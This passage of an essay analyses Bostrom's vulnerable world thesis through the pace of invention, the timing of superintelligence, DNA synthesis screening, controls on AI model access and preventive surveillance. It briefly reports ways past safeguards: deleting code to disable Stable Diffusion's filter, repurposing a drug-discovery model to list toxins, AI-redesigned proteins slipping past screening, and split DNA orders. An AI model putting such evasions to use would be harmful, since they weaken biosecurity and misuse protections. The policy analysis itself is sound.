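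Bostrom advises researchers not to work on bioweapons, laser isotope separation, or ways for one person to alter the Earth's climate, and to think twice before speeding up the development of machines that synthesize DNA. He advises them to work on monitoring disease outbreaks, filtering air and detecting secret weapons programs. Scientists often answer that someone else will make the discovery if they don't. Bostrom replies that their work must have some effect on when the discovery happens, since otherwise it would be a waste of time and money.

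A small change in timing can matter a great deal. If a dangerous technology brings a 1 percent chance of disaster every month until a defense arrives, the total chance of disaster is about 4 percent (1 − 0.99⁴) for a four-month window of vulnerability and about 21 percent (1 − 0.99²⁴) for a two-year window. Shortening the two-year window by one month lowers the chance by about 0.8 percentage points. For a disaster that would kill 1.2 billion people, that saves about 9.5 million lives on average.

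A delay reduces this risk only if it shortens the window. A moratorium that delays the danger by six months, but not the defense, cuts the two-year window to 18 months and the risk to about 17 percent. If the moratorium delays both, the risk stays at 21 percent but comes later. Bostrom thinks postponing the risk could still have some value, because society may be getting better at handling such dangers and because many people would rather a disaster happened after their deaths.

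He also admits that if defense is much harder to develop than attack, the approach can't solve the lasting vulnerability that results. If such a vulnerability carried a 1 percent chance of disaster each month, the cumulative chance would pass one half in less than six years.

### Does every danger have an antidote?

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the overall pace of invention. He assumes that every dangerous invention has at least one antidote among future inventions. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or engineered immune systems could defend against bioterrorism. He suggests defending against easy nukes with blast-resistant buildings, or with nuclear-powered vehicles that would let people live far apart.

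He supports the assumption with his estimate that at most about 1 invention in 500 million is a black ball, which leaves plenty of white balls to serve as antidotes. But having many harmless inventions doesn't mean that any of them would stop a particular pathogen. He also argues that if a world with all possible technologies is safe, something in it must neutralize each danger. That is valid, but Bostrom leaves open whether such a world would be safe, since destruction might keep its advantage over defense even after technology has developed as far as it can.

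Suppose Tabarrok is right about antidotes. He then argues that more people should invent at once, because a danger and its antidote may arrive together. We can calculate how much this helps. Put n inventions in random order, one of them a danger and another its only antidote, and draw them k at a time. The antidote is equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 inventions, and k − 1 of these arrive in the same batch as the danger. If the two arrive in different batches, either is equally likely to come first. The chance that the danger arrives strictly before its antidote is therefore

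½ × (1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1))

| Inventions drawn at a time, out of 100 | Chance that the danger comes first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 0% |

Tabarrok is right that wider progress is safer under his assumptions, but drawing ten inventions at once instead of one lowers the risk by only about 5 percentage points. To halve the risk, people would have to make half of all the remaining inventions before the danger could do any harm. Having several antidotes helps much more. If nine different inventions could each neutralize the danger, the danger would come first only 10 percent of the time, even if inventions arrived one by one.

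### How good a regulator has to be

Tabarrok doesn't object to scientists choosing safer work for themselves, but he doubts that governments can steer research well. A clumsy rule may hold back protective technologies along with dangerous ones. It may also restrain the wrong people. If the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies that wanted to fuel power stations would obey, while North Korea might not. Research can also have uses its sponsors never intended. For example, cheaper ways to make vaccines could make pathogens cheaper to produce too.

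Suppose a regulator holds back ten of the same urn's 100 inventions until people have made the other 90, and that all inventions arrive one at a time. If the danger is among the ten, it precedes its antidote only 4.5 percent of the time, because the antidote would have to be among the other nine and come later. If the regulator misses the danger, the risk rises to 55 percent, because the antidote may be among the ten held back. A regulator who chooses at random catches the danger one time in ten, and the overall risk stays at 50 percent. To do as well as Tabarrok's policy of drawing ten inventions at once, the regulator must catch the danger 19 percent of the time.

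That is a low bar, and people who know some biology can surely pick out dangerous biology better than chance. But the calculation assumes that everyone obeys the rule, which would take agreement between states. Antidotes also tend to come from the same fields as the dangers, so a ban on a whole field would hold them back more often than it would in the random urn. Tabarrok's criticism therefore supports narrow rules more than it supports having no rules.

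### When speed helps

Tabarrok's argument for faster progress is stronger than his argument for wider progress. Acceleration brings distant inventions forward by more time than near ones. If a danger is due in ten years and its antidote in fourteen, doubling the pace brings them in five and seven. The time without an antidote shrinks from four years to two, and if the risk during that time is 1 percent a month, the total risk falls from 38 to 21 percent.

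Speeding up invention to shorten a dangerous period works only if the risk accumulates with time. If each of ten experiments has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 9.6 percent whether scientists run them in a year or over a decade. Speed may also raise the monthly risk, for example by putting the technology in more hands sooner. If doubling the pace halved the period but doubled the monthly risk from 1 to 2 percent, the total risk would be no lower.

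Some protection also doesn't depend on research. Governments need time to negotiate and train inspectors, and faster research doesn't give them more time. If a danger is due in ten years and this kind of protection in twelve, doubling the pace of invention brings the danger in five years but doesn't bring the protection any sooner. The unprotected period grows from two years to seven, and the risk rises from 21 to 57 percent.

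Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the case for speed in more general terms. They call the yearly rate of existential catastrophe δ and let it depend on the level of technology, A. The chance of surviving forever is then

S = e^(−∫δ(A) dt)

where the integral adds up the risk over all future time. If civilization moves through the same levels of technology twice as fast, it spends half as long at each, and the integral halves. If the total was 0.5, the chance of survival rises from 61 to 78 percent. If the total is infinite, survival is impossible, and halving the total or speeding up for a while doesn't change that. Only a permanent acceleration can make survival possible then, and only if civilization passes through the later levels so much faster that the total becomes finite. On these assumptions, faster progress can't reduce the chance of long-term survival, though it can bring a doomed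 civilization's end closer. Anyone who cares about living people has reason to mind that.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case where acceleration is disastrous. The risk at any moment is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which falls as 1/(1 + t)² whatever the pace of research. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. This is an extreme form of the earlier problem of slow-moving governments.

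### Wealth and the willingness to pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless expect acceleration to help, because richer societies can afford more caution. In their main model, a planner decides how much of what technology makes possible to consume. If x is the share consumed, total consumption is Ax, and the yearly risk is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1

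When α = 1 and β = 2, the risk doubles if technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, x. If they instead hold total consumption constant, x halves and so does the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible planner eventually chooses something closer to constant consumption. The risk therefore rises at first and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use for pollution that grows with industry and shrinks with wealth.

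The philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier version of this argument, Aschenbrenner's 2020 model. According to a forum summary of his paper, he objected that the model blamed the danger on consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. The later model lets technology raise the risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this answers his objection. But it still assumes a planner who can trade consumption for safety. In Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition, no one can make the whole world do this, and a company or state that gives up a risky technology may only lose its position to a rival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase risk when policy fails badly enough, and Bostrom's default condition might well be such a failure.

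The other exception is "transition risk", which comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If each experiment carries the same risk however fast experiments are run, speed makes no difference. If running experiments faster makes each one more dangerous, going faster increases the total risk. The December 2025 version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), concludes that in that second case the safest growth rate may be finite but is still above zero, provided that living with present technology carries some risk.

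A simple version shows how the two risks trade off. Let r be the pace of invention, with today's pace equal to 1. Let s be the yearly risk from living with existing technology, and c the yearly risk from experiments at today's pace. Suppose that the experimental risk grows with the square of the pace. Covering a fixed stretch of technology takes a time proportional to 1/r, so the total risk is proportional to

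s/r + c × r

This is lowest at r = √(s/c). The safest pace is twice today's if existing technology is four times as dangerous as the experiments, and half of today's if it is a quarter as dangerous. Nobody knows the ratio, and people's estimates of it for AI differ by far more than a factor of four. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the 2025 version that the safest rate "may easily be high", but it may also be lower than today's.

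Other papers that weigh growth against catastrophe reach different answers because they make different assumptions about this link. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which very powerful AI drives growth and nobody reduces the danger, so faster growth means a higher rate of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds only weak evidence that faster science raises the risk of extinction, and gives about even odds that faster science lowers it. It recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate aims.

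### Offense and defense

Whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders can depend on how much of it both sides have. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), using simple models of ground invasions and software attacks. In both models, as the two sides invested more, the added investment favored the attacker at first and the defender later.

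A rough example shows why this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw found, but the attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
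| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% |

When both sides search badly, the attacker usually finds nothing; when both search moderately well, the attacker nearly always finds something the defender missed; and when both search almost perfectly, the defender misses hardly anything. If AI models help everyone equally, software could become less safe for a while and then much safer, which would be a reason to get through the dangerous stage quickly. Defenders can do better than the table shows if they get the best models first, since they can fix flaws before attackers catch up.

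In software, the defender wins in the end because a program has a limited number of flaws and a repair is permanent. It is much less clear that biology has either property. Defenders can't list new pathogens in advance and work through them, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Air filtration is more promising because it doesn't require knowing which pathogen to expect.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this preference into a general program in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants inventors to favor technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as tools against pandemics and more secure software. Many of these work without an authority deciding who is dangerous, which makes the proposal attractive to people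 who dislike the surveillance Bostrom discusses.

It can be hard to tell whether a technology is defensive. A shield that could stop a retaliatory nuclear strike would make a first strike safer for the country that owned it, which could open a Type-2a vulnerability. Defense against criminals and terrorists is a safer choice because the people it protects have less reason to become attackers.

### What delay costs

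Bostrom's argument for caution assumes that the world loses little by waiting. In a note to the 2019 paper, he considers the possibility that it loses a lot, which he calls the "bleeding world hypothesis". This might be the view of someone who cares a great deal about people now alive, who are dying of old age, or about suffering that better technology could end. There may also be a constant danger of destruction from outside events such as natural disasters, so that the total risk grows with every year of waiting. On such views, natural causes could do more damage than any invention.

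He developed the first of these ideas much further in a working paper on AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would give them 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, then launching at a risk x of killing everybody increases life expectancy as long as

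(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. The figure of 97 percent compares launching now with never launching at all, so it doesn't mean that anyone should accept such a risk when waiting could reduce it.

In Bostrom's models that allow waiting, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. He expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until the system exists and pausing before its full release. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds tests to the model, the best policy is to launch soon if a system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

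How long to wait depends heavily on whose losses count. Suppose a launch today carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. If each year of waiting loses a constant share b of what we hope to save, and the risk shrinks at a continuous rate r (here about 10.5 percent a year), the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to b/(r + b).

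| What waiting costs | Yearly loss | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Other threats to humanity's survival (invented figure) | 0.1% | about 22 years |
| Deaths at the present world rate | 0.76% | nearly 4 years |
| Deaths at the constant rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | none |

The last two rows both concern people now alive. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the population. His simplification makes a short delay look more than three times as harmful as it would be, because most people are unlikely to die soon. The error is smaller for long delays, because more of today's population would die during them.

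The first row is for someone who cares most about whether humanity survives. McAleese (2022) frames the choice in the same way in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but prolongs exposure to other dangers that it might have removed, such as engineered pathogens. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined.

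Bostrom left this perspective out of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, though it dominated his earlier work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the omission infuriating, because the calculation can influence policy while Bostrom can say that he never recommended its conclusion. He adds that most people would refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In a forum post introducing the paper, Bostrom acknowledges that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. Futurism reports that when an interviewer objected that extinction also means no more births, Bostrom answered that he was asking what would be best for people now alive.

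Häggström's point about consent is strong, but it also applies to delay. An elderly or gravely ill person who would take the gamble would lose their only chance if others chose to wait. A vote wouldn't undo their loss, and future generations, who have the most to lose from extinction, can't vote.

### The calls to slow down AI

The most drastic proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing facilities it needs, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

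Amodei's change of emphasis is more surprising. Häggström quotes the end of Amodei's January 2026 essay, "We have no time to lose", and complains that Amodei treats pushing ahead as the only option. By September, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model an overall slowing of technology, which is different from slowing only the most advanced AI. They point out that holding back particular technologies may reduce risk more than changing the general pace. If vaccine research, network security and safety testing continue while new models wait, the delay shortens the window. But the delay could also hold back all three, because advanced AI could speed them up. Slowing AI makes most sense when a more capable model would add more to the danger than to the protection, and this may differ between fields. In the software table, for example, a pause halfway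 would leave people in the worst rows for longer.

A pause can also fail in ways that leave the world worse off. For example, Bostrom notes that a pause could come too early and discredit later warnings, exempt the military, or turn into a permanent ban. Work might also move to less careful developers. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trains large models. If costs kept falling as fast as Pilz and colleagues found, many more developers could afford a dangerous model when the pause ended. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to stop research on algorithms as well, but such a ban would be much harder to enforce than one on large computing centers.

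The leaders would also lose their advantage if they paused alone. If the developers of closed models stopped for six months while the developers of open-weight models kept their pace, most of the lead that AISI measured in cyberattack skills would disappear, and defenders would have less time in which they could use better models than attackers. A company acting alone can still delay a release it considers unsafe, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the ability to carry out cyberattacks would keep spreading unless the developers of open-weight models slowed down too, including the Chinese companies that make several of the best ones.

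## Restricting access and adapting society

Even if efforts to control the pace of invention fail to prevent a dangerous capability, people can still limit who gets it and prepare for its misuse. Short of mass surveillance, Bostrom considers four measures: keeping dangerous information secret, restricting materials and instruments, deterring attackers by catching more of them, and taking more care over risky work. He thinks each can help against some threats but none offers general protection.

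The easy nukes story showed how secrecy and controls on materials can fail, and deterrence doesn't work on the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom calls extra caution "weak and limited". One careful government can do little about an arms race, and in a Type-0 case, a careful first laboratory achieves little if careless ones soon get the same technology. Risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads someone to act.

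Controls on materials are more promising in biology, where the ingredients are rarer than glass, though more common than enriched uranium. Besides vetting laboratory staff, Bostrom suggests licences to discourage amateur genetic engineering and limits on access to some advanced instruments. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Building a virus from its sequence requires physical DNA, so a supplier can stop an attacker who already has all the information.

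Governments can also refuse to pay for the most dangerous research. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, said a July 2026 policy recognizes "categories of research too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### Screening orders for DNA

The American government first issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the White House required life scientists, as a condition of federal funding, to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from suppliers that followed its screening rules. The health department summarizes those rules in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to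 revise or replace them. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes rules that take full force in October 2027. Federally funded life scientists must buy DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

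The policy covers the laboratory machines that Bostrom would prefer to keep off the general market. A laboratory may still own one, but apart from limited offline use, the machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. A privately owned machine therefore works much like the monitored service he proposed.

The policy still leaves large gaps. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from anyone. 王 (2026) reports three American specialists' reactions in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report that draws on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he is unsure that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt also welcomes the policy, but says an attacker could stay below the length limit by ordering many short pieces from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall points out that the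 rules apply only in the United States and only to new machines, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch.

Screening software also needs maintenance. In October 2025, researchers reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past it in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies sent out fixes before the study appeared. This ended well only because well-intentioned researchers found the gap first.

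*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen and that each catches nine dangerous orders in ten. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then fails 72 percent of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen always succeeds. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Reporting refused orders also helps if it leads to arrests. An attacker who can keep trying has a 63 percent chance of getting through within three random attempts, compared with 28 percent if the first refusal leads to an arrest.

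Screening that stopped 72 percent of attempts would not make up for very wide access. In the earlier illustration with 82 million people able to act, it would cut the expected number of incidents from 8.2 to 2.3 a year, which still leaves a 90 percent chance of at least one each year. If only 30,000 specialists could act, it would cut the annual chance of an incident from 0.3 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

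Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support is partly self-interested, though that doesn't make the proposal worse. Manufacturers that screen now compete with ones that skip the expense, and stricter control of DNA takes some pressure off AI companies to restrict their models.

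A national law would still leave foreign suppliers free to sell elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because suppliers abroad want access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. The advocacy group ARI (2026) notes that the European Commission has put screening into a biotechnology bill. But suppliers without American customers would not have the market incentive to screen, and an attacker would look for one of them.

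### Controlling who can use an AI model

A company that hosts its own AI model can do much of what a DNA supplier does. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes filters on what users ask and what the model answers, identity checks, and bans on people who break the rules. A host can also look at a user's behavior over many requests, which is more informative than any single request. These safeguards work poorly when harmless and harmful requests look the same. For example, a question about breaking into a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. The safeguards also stop working when users have their own copy of the model. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, people could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

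Staged access gives some people a dangerous ability before others. In September 2026, after rating GPT-6 Astra "critical" in cybersecurity, OpenAI limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported. The public version refuses advanced requests, and OpenAI plans to loosen the limits for more users through its Daybreak program. The delay gives defenders a head start until another company releases a comparable model without such limits. Vetting can also admit the wrong person. Bruce Ivins, the apparent sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, worked in biodefense and would probably have looked like an ideal early user of a biology model.

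Export controls on chips limit who can train the largest models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that their value depends on the goal. If a government wants to limit how many countries or companies can build the most advanced models, which may take hundreds of thousands of chips, the controls are realistic. If it wants to keep a fixed ability away from terrorists, the controls soon become useless, because costs fall until a few chips in a basement are enough. Toner told Robert Wiblin in an interview that American policymakers had never really agreed on what the chip controls were for.

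Some dangerous models don't need many chips. Anderljung and Hazell describe how, in 2021, two researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it seek them instead. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins within a few hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the model with public data and software, so no company or chip supplier could have stopped someone else from doing the same. Making and spreading such a chemical is much harder than listing it, and controls on ingredients could still stop an attacker at that point.

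Limits on releasing a model's weights determine whether people can use it without going through its developer. They are the most important of the AI measures because safeguards and staged access depend on them. But they work only if every developer of a comparable model adopts them and keeps its weights from being stolen.

### When a restriction is worth what it costs

Most people who buy DNA or ask an AI model about viruses have good reasons. Anderljung and Hazell call the resulting problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and propose two ratios for judging it. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio compares how much of the harm a restriction prevents with how much of the value it destroys. (Their verbal definition has the second ratio upside down, but their formula has it this way round.)

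Let H be the harm, U the value of legitimate use, and h and u the shares of each that the restriction removes. It does more good than harm if hH is greater than uU, which is the same as

(H ÷ U) × (h ÷ u) > 1

Suppose a model's legitimate uses are worth ten times the harm from its misuse. A filter that stops 90 percent of the harm and 3 percent of the legitimate use prevents harm worth three times the value it blocks, so it is well worth having. If it blocked 15 percent of legitimate use instead, the harm prevented would be only 0.6 times the value blocked, and the filter would not be worth having.

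The score can fall even if the filter doesn't change. If a comparable open-weight model comes out and nine in ten malicious users switch to it, the first filter prevents only 9 percent of the harm. If it still blocks 3 percent of legitimate use, its score drops to 0.3. Legitimate users can switch too, which reduces the legitimate use lost to the filter, but malicious users have a stronger reason to switch. A company or regulator therefore needs to repeat the calculation whenever a new model appears elsewhere.

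Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later in the chain from capability to harm, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, because by then it is easier to tell misuse from legitimate use. They support restricting the capability itself when later measures don't work well enough, the harm is very large, or a restriction would hardly affect legitimate users. They doubt that a language model can reliably refuse to write fraudulent emails, which look much like marketing, but they favor restricting models that predict toxins. A Type-1 vulnerability meets their first two conditions almost by definition. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a pathogen that kills 1.2 billion people would cause an average of 120,000 deaths a year.

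That figure depends on a probability nobody knows. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject cost-benefit calculations of this kind for AI because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on, and people's guesses differ by orders of magnitude. Their objection is strong against costly restrictions, but the case for a well-targeted restriction depends much less on the guess. If DNA screening stopped 72 percent of the harm and cost honest customers 1 percent of the value of their purchases, it would be worthwhile if the harm exceeded about one-seventieth of the purchases' total value. People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of fifty could therefore all find the restriction worthwhile.

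### Keeping capabilities rare or preparing for their spread

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed keeping AI that could cause a catastrophe out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors. Toner summarizes their plan as tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards that make models less helpful to attackers. They compare these measures to controls on nuclear weapons.

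Toner agrees about the danger, but she thinks trying to keep such an ability scarce indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive. She imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium each year. At first inspectors need only watch enrichment plants, but eventually they must watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She would treat the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer", during which governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could develop vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment, improve outbreak detection, and help power companies and hospitals improve their computer security. She supports delaying the release of dangerous capabilities to lengthen the buffer, and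 better forecasting to start it earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already made the general case for adaptation, which it defines as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that policymakers should reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They expect enforcement to become harsher as training gets cheaper. They also think restriction would make society fragile. If a few companies supply everyone, one flaw in a popular model exposes every product that uses it, much as worms in the 2000s spread among computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. A leak of a model's weights would do more damage in a country that had relied on secrecy and neglected its other defenses.

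The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* estimates that restriction can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. It compares calls for restriction with earlier attempts to limit encryption software, which the American government eventually abandoned. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is a fair warning that governments can misjudge a technology, but encryption was mainly a defensive tool, which a recipe for a pandemic virus is unlikely to be.

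The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Toner wants to delay releases, and she suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation also mean a delay of a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan count stricter screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials as resilience, although both restrict access. They chiefly oppose restricting general-purpose models, because it burdens many harmless users and gives a few companies and officials a lot of power.

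They also concede that part of their program could backfire. They divide resilience into four groups of policies. Three should help whatever happens with AI: protecting institutions such as a free press, building expertise in government, and developing defenses and early-warning systems. The fourth includes releasing models openly to increase competition, which would make a superintelligent system harder to control if anyone built one. They would pursue this fourth group cautiously for now and be ready to change course. But developers can't recall published weights, so this is the weakest part of the proposal.

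### Which arrives first

The claim that restriction buys only a few months depends on what developers choose to publish. If the cost of reproducing a capability halves every six and a half months, as the trends in chips and algorithms implied, one that costs $100 million today comes within reach of smaller budgets at these times:

| Budget | Time until the capability is affordable |
|---|---|
| $10 million | nearly 2 years |
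| $1 million | about 3½ years |
| $10,000 | about 7 years |

Open-weight models, by contrast, trail the best closed ones by only months. Most of the buffer against individuals and small groups disappears when someone else pays for the training and publishes the weights. If no developer released weights with a particular dangerous ability, the buffer could last for years, which makes the case for restriction stronger than its critics allow. But the estimate is rough, and training a model on a stronger model's answers can copy its abilities at much lower cost. A single developer releasing such weights would also shorten the buffer to months again.

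Whether a few months is long enough depends on the field. Software suits quick adaptation. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years programs have found flaws faster than people can, and that defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. The slow part is getting schools, hospitals and small government offices to install the fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan say these places will be at real risk, and that AI companies' existing efforts to help defenders are not enough.

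Vaccines are slower to deploy. In 2020, scientists needed only days to design some Covid-19 vaccines after the genome was published online, but testing took until December, and most of the world waited much longer for a dose. Society has to adapt before a pathogen is released, since the release may happen only once. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness partly for this reason and partly because they also help against natural pandemics.

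Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the same controls on materials and equipment work whether or not the attacker used AI. But AI could greatly increase the number of people who try to get past those controls, and therefore the number who succeed.

A calculation shows how restriction and adaptation work together. Suppose a release would kill 1.5 billion people in an unprepared world, but vaccines, protective equipment and early detection could cut this to 150 million. Reaching Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths would then take eight releases instead of one. At the incident rates from the earlier illustration, the average time to devastation is as follows.

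| | 30,000 people able to act | 82 million people able to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared world | about 330 years | about 6 weeks |
| Prepared world | about 2,700 years | about 1 year |

In this example, limiting how many people can make the pathogen matters far more than reducing the deaths from each attack. If anyone could make it, adaptation alone would leave the world in a hopeless position, although governments would surely react after the first release. Restriction alone works well while it lasts, but if it failed, the unprepared world would move from the first column to the second. The best reason to do both is therefore that restriction may fail, while adaptation takes time and may not be good enough.

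Toner admits that her approach could fail if several dangers arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation more capable. She also limits the approach to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape control.

Governments' slowness may be the more immediate problem. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial that summer found only modest help, so the buffer has probably lasted longer than she feared. Even so, the United States will have taken 29 months, from the May 2025 order to October 2027, to replace one set of DNA rules with another that still omits private buyers. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the neglect of resilience on the number of agencies and legislators who must cooperate to fund it, whereas a president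 acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. If preparation takes years and the buffer lasts months, governments have to start before any model has the ability, when it is hardest to persuade anyone to pay.

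## Preventive policing and total surveillance

Vaccines, DNA screening and limits on AI models would all let some attackers through. If almost anyone could make the weapon, those few might be enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing, in which a state watches people closely enough to stop anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. He thinks it is the only one of the specific countermeasures he lists that points toward a general solution to Type-1 vulnerabilities.

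Such policing would have to be extremely reliable. In the earlier illustration, with 82 million people able to act, there were 8.2 successful attacks a year. The table shows the risk that would remain if police stopped a given share of those attacks.

| Share of attacks stopped | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | practically 100% |
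| 99% | 7.9% | 99.97% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 56% |
| 99.99% | 0.08% | 7.9% |

Stopping 99 percent of attacks would leave about eight destroyed cities a century if each attack destroyed one city. That would be terrible, but far below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. The same success rate would only postpone the disaster if a single pathogen release could devastate civilization.

In Bostrom's account, whether police could reach such rates depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent activity. If watchers had an even chance each day of noticing a plot, they would catch 99.9 percent of plots that take ten days, but only half of those that take an afternoon. In practice the gain from extra days would be smaller, because a disguise that works one day will probably work the next. Bostrom still finds it plausible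 that a state making full use of today's technology could protect against many Type-1 vulnerabilities.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and cars. In a note, Bostrom says he gave the tag its Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of how such a system could be used.

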